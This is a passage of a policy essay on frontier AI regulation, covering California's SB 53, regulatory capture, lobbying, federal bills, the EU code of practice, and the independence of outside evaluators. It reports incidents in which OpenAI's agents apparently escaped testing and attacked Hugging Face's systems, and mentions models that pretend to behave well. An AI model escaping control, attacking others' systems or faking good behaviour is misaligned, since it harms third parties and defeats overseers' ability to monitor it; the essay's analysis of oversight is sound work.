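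In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This looks like the opposite of the pattern in the chemical industry, although the AI study measured what companies had published, and large companies can afford more people to write reports.

A more important difference is that King and Lenox could measure pollution independently of Responsible Care, because the law made every large plant report it, whether or not its owner had joined. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI. To repeat their study, a researcher would need to know how often each developer's models escape a test environment or help with something dangerous, at companies with and without strong frameworks, and the developers hold those records.

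### What the law adds in California

Senate Bill 53 was supposed to provide some of that information. It also gives legal force to a document that the company writes. Lawmakers defined catastrophic risk by its results, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Each large developer then chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls this a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

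A developer that breaks its published framework can be fined. A large developer must also publish a report before releasing a new model and send California's emergency office a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about compliance, but the public cannot sue over a breach, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

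A $1 million fine is small for a frontier developer. OpenAI's computing budget, roughly $50 billion a year, equals that amount about every ten minutes. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and the embarrassment might hurt more than the money. The law's protection for whistleblowers may also matter more than the fine, because employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company follows its framework, and they can sue if the company retaliates.

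The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer risks a penalty if it writes "we will pause" and then doesn't, but it can hardly break a promise that "we may consider pausing". Anthropic's documents suggest that this worry is justified. Stelling and colleagues assessed its voluntary general safety policy instead of its Californian compliance framework, which the state could enforce, because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The law allowed this, because developers may amend their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain the change.

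### The first year

The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) explains that the state will not publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and that the summary will combine the figures and omit companies' names. This makes the law's first year hard to judge. The summary will help officials see trends, but researchers will not be able to use it to compare developers the way King and Lenox compared factories.

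The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi (2026) and a dozen others, is mainly a guide to carrying out the law. The title describes the bargain, in which companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and the state verifies what they claim. A year after the law passed, the report still treats basic matters as open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Its conclusion is that the law is a critical first step, but that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The trusting half of the bargain was therefore in place sooner than the verifying half. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers OpenAI, but the criticism hardly flatters either company.)

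The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in what California's law requires developers to report. A loss of control clearly counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, but an attack by escaped agents on another company's computers may not count unless it does catastrophic damage or the model deceived its developer to get around its controls. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models in training for this kind of break-in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed Senate Bill 1047 two years earlier.

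Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and did not ask for the penalties in the frontier AI law. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state apparently got this figure through its investigation and not through routine reports.

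The penalties would be $2,500 per defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which could matter much more. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

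If Bonta wins, a voluntary assurance will have become enforceable without a frontier AI statute, much as Cato hopes the accord will. Companies would then have to be more careful about what they tell the public. Some would improve their safety, and others would probably say less, so the state would still need rules that do not depend on companies' promises.

Governor Newsom's advisers proposed rules of that kind two days after the lawsuit. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also have to report any loss of control,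 even if it hurt no one. The state could cap the share of computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI.

| Arrangement | Who defines the danger | Who decides | Who knows | Who owns | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own framework | The developer | The developer | The developer; the public can read the framework | No change | No change |
| White House Accord | The developers, within broad areas | The developer | The company's board and its auditors | No change | No change |
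| Senate Bill 53 | Legislature defines catastrophe; the developer sets the thresholds | The developer; the attorney general can sue | The state; the public sees frameworks and, later, combined incident figures | No change | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| California's recommendations of November 2026 | The state | The developer, within state standards; the state can order a shutdown | The state and independent evaluators | No change for companies; money for a public computing cluster | Wider access to public computing |

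Of the four, only the recommendations would take the thresholds and the final decision in an emergency away from the developer, and they are not yet law. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (Wiblin), by a podcast host who supports the plan, points out that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. Making it take effect immediately would require a two-thirds majority in both houses. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the standards, the incident reports and the shutdown power, but did not mention the cap on AI research by AI, probably the limit developers would find hardest to accept.

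## Who writes the rules

Newsom's advisers want California, rather than the companies, to set safety standards for frontier AI. But the officials who write those standards will still depend on the expertise of the companies, which also lobby, fund election campaigns and draft bills. Critics often call this regulatory capture, but that accusation needs more evidence than a company's involvement, because its influence can make a rule better as well as worse.

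### What counts as capture

George Stigler's classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains regulation as a trade between companies and politicians. Companies want subsidies and limits on new competitors, which only governments can provide, and politicians want votes and campaign money. Suppose a rule costs 330 million Americans a dollar each and earns one company $330 million. The company will lobby hard for it, but hardly any citizen will give up an afternoon to oppose it. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and where railways carried freight over longer distances, which left them less exposed to competition from trucks.

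*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars had become too quick to diagnose capture. It reserves the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show that regulation shifted in this way and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

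1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute.
2. That policy shifted away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry sought the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, under which a rule still does some good. Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken a rule instead of using it to keep competitors out.

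Looser definitions of capture make the charge easier to prove but less informative. Dickinson cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture in the broad sense as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, a safety group that wins an amendment has also captured the legislature. Ball adds that capture doesn't have to involve corruption, and that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might also try to steer an AI regulator if they feared for their income.

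A company's support for a rule is, on its own, weak evidence of whom the rule benefits. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, it said that the leading developers had already adopted similar safety practices and that the law would hold all of them to that standard. Without the law, it argued, competition might tempt them to cut back on those practices. A company could have written the same statement to protect its lead or because it sincerely feared a race to the bottom. Opposition is no better as evidence, since companies also oppose rules that are bad.

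### How companies influence policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies might achieve it. The experts worried mainly about corrosive capture, meaning no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The table lists the channels of influence they mentioned most often.

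| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials and legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money influences what researchers study and say |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people they admire |
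| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

These numbers measure how many of the experts shared each concern, not how much influence each channel has. Seventeen experts is a small sample, and they may notice open attempts at persuasion more easily than quiet ones.

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that capture is a serious problem for any plan that relies on regulation to make AI safe. Dickinson takes from Metcalf three features that make AI especially vulnerable to capture: rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and regulators who know much less than the companies. These features make capture more likely, but they don't show that it has happened.

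Supplying information is probably the hardest form of company influence to stop, because officials need the information. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments with more than 30 federal rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since businesses often know best how a rule will work in practice.

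The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, recently estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. A legislator who doubts the estimate would need an economist and some time to produce another.

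Companies also influence research by paying for it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Even without instructions from a funder, a laboratory that depends on a company for money or computing power may avoid questions the company would dislike. Wei and his co-authors therefore recommend independent funding for AI research and more technical expertise in government.

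Staff move between government and companies too. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that by May 2025 Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government's AI Safety Institute. It also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Albergotti gives no evidence that officials had gone easy on Anthropic in the hope of a job, which would suggest capture. The hires may even have reduced the company's influence at the time, since they irritated the Trump administration.

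### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000, while Meta spent about $24 million. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of its lobbying has little to do with safety, including at least $90,000 spent in California in the past year to promote policies that favour data centres.

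Far more money went into the November 2026 elections, from both sides of the argument over regulation. The table uses NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light, uniform federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Backers | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others |
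| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future has the better record partly because many of the candidates it chose to back held safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept showing that Brockman and his wife gave the group $25 million. That was their own money rather than OpenAI's. Meta budgeted $65 million for its separate campaign against regulation, then withdrew $25 million of it.

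The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First's side spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary 35% to 39%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier AI bills, won a seat with help from Public First.

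Stigler's theory fits this contest badly because it assumes that an industry agrees on what it wants. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz funded networks on opposite sides of the question of whether states may regulate frontier AI. Still, NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, backed largely by technology money. A voter who wanted to break up the companies or own part of them would have found little support from either network.

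Spending on lobbying does not reliably buy results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had lobbied against the ban, according to Albergotti, while much of the industry wanted a single national standard. In 2026 CCIA asked the governor of Connecticut to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### From Senate Bill 1047 to Senate Bill 53

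California is a better place to look for capture because the texts of its bills show what changed. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to Wiener asking him to weaken Senate Bill 1047. It wanted the state to punish developers after they caused harm but have much less power to enforce safety rules beforehand, and it opposed a new state office for frontier models. In August, legislators dropped the office and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

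OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz continued to oppose the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Other opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded an AI start-up. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li and two other academics to lead a working group on what should replace it. Senate Bill 53 followed a year later.

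| Duty | Senate Bill 1047, as passed in 2024 | Senate Bill 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Take reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
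| Cloud companies | Check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, for a first violation that causes or threatens serious harm | $1 million per violation |

The first bill would have capped the penalty for a model that cost $1.4 billion to train at $140 million. The second bill did add a requirement that developers must now regularly tell the state about risks from models they use only internally. Legislators had also planned to include outside audits but removed them in September 2025. That month Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, as KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported.

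Policy clearly shifted toward what the industry wanted, which meets the second part of the test. The amendments of August 2024 meet the third part, because Anthropic asked for them and the bill's author confirmed that he had agreed to them. It is less clear whether the veto does, because prominent politicians and academics lobbied for it as well as companies, and Newsom might have made the same decision without the companies.

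The first part, the public interest, is the hardest. Newsom objected that Senate Bill 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet he signed Senate Bill 53, which also singles out the largest models and companies, so his stated objection doesn't explain his change of position well. He could reply that a crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law than in one with heavy liability. Ball, who opposed the first bill, praised the second for its "respect for technical reality", according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53*.

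People who think that liability and audits would have made AI safer have a good case that this is weak, corrosive capture. The case fails if those missing duties would have done more harm than good. Either way, this isn't strong capture, because California is better informed with Senate Bill 53 than it would be with no law.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI asked Congress to pass a law that builds on those of California, New York and Illinois and overrides state laws covering the same frontier risks. States could still regulate other matters, such as child protection and electricity use.

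The blueprint goes further than California's law in several ways. Large developers would have to undergo an annual outside audit, protect model weights from theft, and submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, before public release. OpenAI also rejects blanket protection from liability. This is a considerable change from 2025, when the company asked the White House to combine relief from state laws with voluntary cooperation.

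But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Mandatory tests would begin only once CAISI had enough skill and capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore concludes that the requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry out the tests. It also warns that vague terms can delay enforcement for years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials have still not settled which incidents count as critical.

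OpenAI writes that the pace of AI should not be "left to any one lab", but also that developers should stay responsible for deployment decisions. These statements are hard to reconcile if a company releases a model against CAISI's advice. OpenAI can reasonably say that an inexperienced office should not hold up every release. That is a reason to delay giving CAISI a veto, but it doesn't explain why CAISI should never have one.

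The blueprint also asks companies to report critical incidents involving deployed models. Under that wording, OpenAI might not have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face, because its agents carried it out during an internal evaluation.

None of this proves capture, because Congress has not enacted the blueprint. It does show the kind of outcome that the second part of the test is meant to detect. If Congress adopted the blueprint as written, California could probably not give itself the shutdown power that Newsom's advisers want, and no federal office would have that power either. The developer would then have more power at release than either level of government.

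### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Most readers compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

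The main complaint was about the bar for blocking a model. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order a halt, and no other department or official could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

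Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under the draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

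Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and they would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so strengthening the rules would take a new act of Congress.

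The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should not displace state laws unless it enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest in Anthropic's own framework. Bores argued that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law. His comments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

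Bullock, more generous than most critics, called the draft a "pretty reasonable" bill and said that other frontier laboratories had offered less. Under the draft, auditors would have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act and would be employed on a continuing basis. He also saw a legitimate reason to limit emergency powers, since a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse them. Two of Anthropic's models had been switched off for 18 days in June.

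Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the criticism within days, and Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino admitted that the wording on state laws needed improvement and promised to make clear that states could regulate evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful standard of proof in court but agreed that it must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He noted that a court could also halt a model's internal use, and that developers would have to report a model that broke out and gained access to outside systems. Anthropic was also considering how to stop companies from choosing evaluators for their leniency.

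Cimino said that the damage threshold came from California law. California uses the same number to define the catastrophes that developers must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft would have used it to decide when the government may intervene. A high threshold in a planning rule leaves some smaller accidents out of the plan, but in a rule for government intervention it can leave officials unable to act.

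Cimino also compared the court procedure with emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that a judge there can temporarily restrain an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. Anthropic could have copied that part too, which would have let the government act quickly and the company challenge the order soon afterwards.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the draft is an open attempt to influence legislation, but Congress has not adopted it, so there is no policy shift to explain. Part of it also has a plausible public purpose, since distrust of the White House is a good reason to require a judge's approval. But that distrust doesn't explain why Anthropic would also have stopped California from suspending a dangerous model, because the president doesn't control California. That provision fits a company's interest in facing fewer authorities much better than it fits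 a worry about presidential abuse.

So far, events have moved against the draft. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would survive, and Obernolte had not agreed by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues. Amodei then endorsed a federal floor himself. InfoCom reports that he would also keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the new rules.

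One report could change this assessment. According to Newsquawk, unnamed sources told Punchbowl that three senators were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If that is right, Anthropic had enough influence to delay the bill, which would help with the third part of the test. But the first two parts depend on whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

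### The European code of practice

In the European Union, by contrast, legislators passed the AI Act, with its binding duties, before inviting companies to help work out the details in a code of practice for general-purpose models. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process in September 2024. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote three drafts, and the final code appeared in July 2025.

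Model developers had better access than civil society groups to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups mostly had to compete for attention in large online meetings. The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the main list of risks to a list that developers would only consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process that month in protest at how the code treated information risks.

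The final code requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion in choosing them. The code kept a requirement for independent outside evaluation in most cases, while Senate Bill 53 has no such requirement.

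The table compares the code and the three American proposals under the five questions.

| Proposal | Who defines the danger | Who decides | Who knows | Who owns | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress; CAISI designs tests | The developer | CAISI and auditors; the public sees findings | No change | Mandatory tests only for the most capable models |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Congress and a regulator that can write rules | The developer; officials have an emergency shutdown power | Licensed evaluators and officials | No change | Covers developers above 10²⁶ operations |
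| Anthropic's draft | Congress, in three risk categories | The developer, unless a federal court blocks the model | Evaluators and Commerce; the public sees test findings | No change | Covers frontier developers only |
| European code | The AI Act and the code, with some choice for the developer | The developer; the Commission can restrict or recall | The Commission and outside evaluators | No change | Simpler compliance for smaller companies |

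The evidence of unequal access in Europe is stronger than the evidence that this access changed the text. Developers could welcome the move from mandatory to optional treatment of discrimination, so the second part of the test is arguably met for that issue. But the AI Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, and many discriminatory systems are less advanced. The chairs therefore had a legal reason for the change that doesn't depend on lobbying. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to match each company's comments and workshop requests with the changes between drafts.

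Companies also had less to gain from weakening the code than from weakening an American bill, because the code could not remove the duties in the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both, but each has to show by other means that it complies.

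## Whether outside evaluators can be independent

The European code of practice asks developers to let independent outside evaluators assess their riskiest models in most cases. But it calls only for "appropriate" access and doesn't say what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. Most other proposals also rely on outside evaluators, people or bodies outside the developer that test its models or audit its practices. Regulators can't act on dangers they don't know about, so if evaluators see very little or are afraid to offend the companies, developers will keep much of the power that the law tries to take from them.

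### What an evaluator needs

To find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network, an evaluator needs to test a version without safeguards as well as the finished product, because the safeguards may hide what the model can do. The evaluator also needs information about the model's training and enough time. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

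METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the center said it could not reliably judge the model's risky abilities until it had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning (additional training).

An evaluator also needs funding that the company doesn't control, since a company can replace an auditor who keeps finding faults. It needs the freedom to publish, or bad results may never become public. And someone, usually a regulator, must have a duty to act on the findings. Otherwise the developer can release the model even if the evaluators report serious problems.

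Anthropic has a similar list, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It wants evaluators to have independence, enough access, the freedom to publish, and expertise, including the ability to notice when a model only pretends to behave well. Expertise is a sensible addition, but the list doesn't mention anyone who must act on what the evaluators find.

### Auditors whom the company hires

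Illinois Senate Bill 315 will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Companies hire their financial auditors the same way, and this arrangement gives auditors a reason to please their clients.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test different rules on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

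1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The ordinary audits found only 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements found 59%. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so better incentives improved the reports even when the auditors were the same.

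Emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant and reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators. The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

### A market with five clients

Gujarat had hundreds of plants to audit, while frontier AI has five leading developers. ARI says there is no healthy market in private verification yet.

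ARI would have developers pay their fees into a central fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. A developer could no longer punish a verifier by withholding its fee. The fund would probably work just as well even if the country had only two verifiers.

Random assignment would help less, because with three qualified verifiers and five developers, each verifier would soon be assigned to every developer again. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer, but a verifier that earned equal amounts from the five developers would still get 20% from each. A verifier could not meet a 10% cap without other customers, which may be why ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

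It would also be harder to check the auditors' work. An engineer can measure the soot from a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Two skilled teams might honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so there would be no known right answer on which to base a bonus for accuracy. A regulator could still ask a second team to repeat a test. ARI would introduce this in stages. At first, government staff would do all the examinations. Once some accredited verifiers exist, each developer would choose one for each type of risk, and both the verifier and the government would examine it. In a mature market, a second verifier assigned by the government would take over most of the government's share of the examinations. Any marked difference between two examiners' findings would prompt a review.

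California is trying something between a free market and government examiners. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the state will soon start designating and overseeing the organisations that verify AI risks. As introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 813 offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-designated body certified them, much as in Ball's plan. An early version of the other bill on the subject, Assembly Bill 1405, would have made AI auditors register with a state agency, where the public could report misconduct.

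Designated auditors can lose their designation as well as their clients, and designation is stricter than the self-certification in Anthropic's draft bill. But if developers can still choose and pay any verifier on the state's list, they will have a reason to choose the most lenient one. Ball's competing certifiers would face the same pressure to be lenient. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that they would have to be strong.

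### Evaluators inside the company

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR researchers access to its systems much like that of its own employees. They have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, privileged legal advice and the models' architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

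Other evaluators have worse terms than METR, the only organisation in the top one of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs the company's approval before it publishes anything. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but don't have the access an employee has. Anthropic decides who else can join the top tier.

METR's record suggests that it will use this freedom. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently didn't cost METR its place. (Anthropic also gains credibility by keeping a critic around.)

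But six people can't examine everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish its findings and hope that customers, officials or Anthropic's executives respond. Amodei's November principles would make the arrangement more like bank supervision, because embedded evaluators could work for the government and regulators could block a model.

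### The invited investigation at OpenAI

METR had less freedom at OpenAI that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. It said investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI agreed to let METR assess how the models had behaved.

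In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt, from the safety group Redwood Research, was on contract to it. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI twice invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in their data. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, questioned staff and ran experiments.

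OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repetition. The investigators could therefore report much of what the models had done, but they could not check whether OpenAI's remedies would work. This limit matters because investigators who cannot choose where to look will find it hard to discover the worst problems. In a separate experiment, Duflo and her colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some plants in Gujarat and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than when the regulator chose which plants to inspect.

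The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and credits. Credits are better than a fee because they can't pay anyone's salary, but a company could still make a large investigation unaffordable by withdrawing them. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they needed the credits to run AI agents, which did much of the analysis and which they describe as often unreliable. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that one of the models under investigation had helped to analyse the evidence.

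OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft's emphasis and tone. They say they disclosed every other redaction that was important to their conclusions.

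Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stand by its conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it also shows that refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator independent if the company can decide not to invite it back.

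OpenAI published its 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan of action, but the investigators did not see it before publication, and no official had a duty to respond to their findings. California's attorney general, by contrast, could subpoena information from OpenAI without an invitation.

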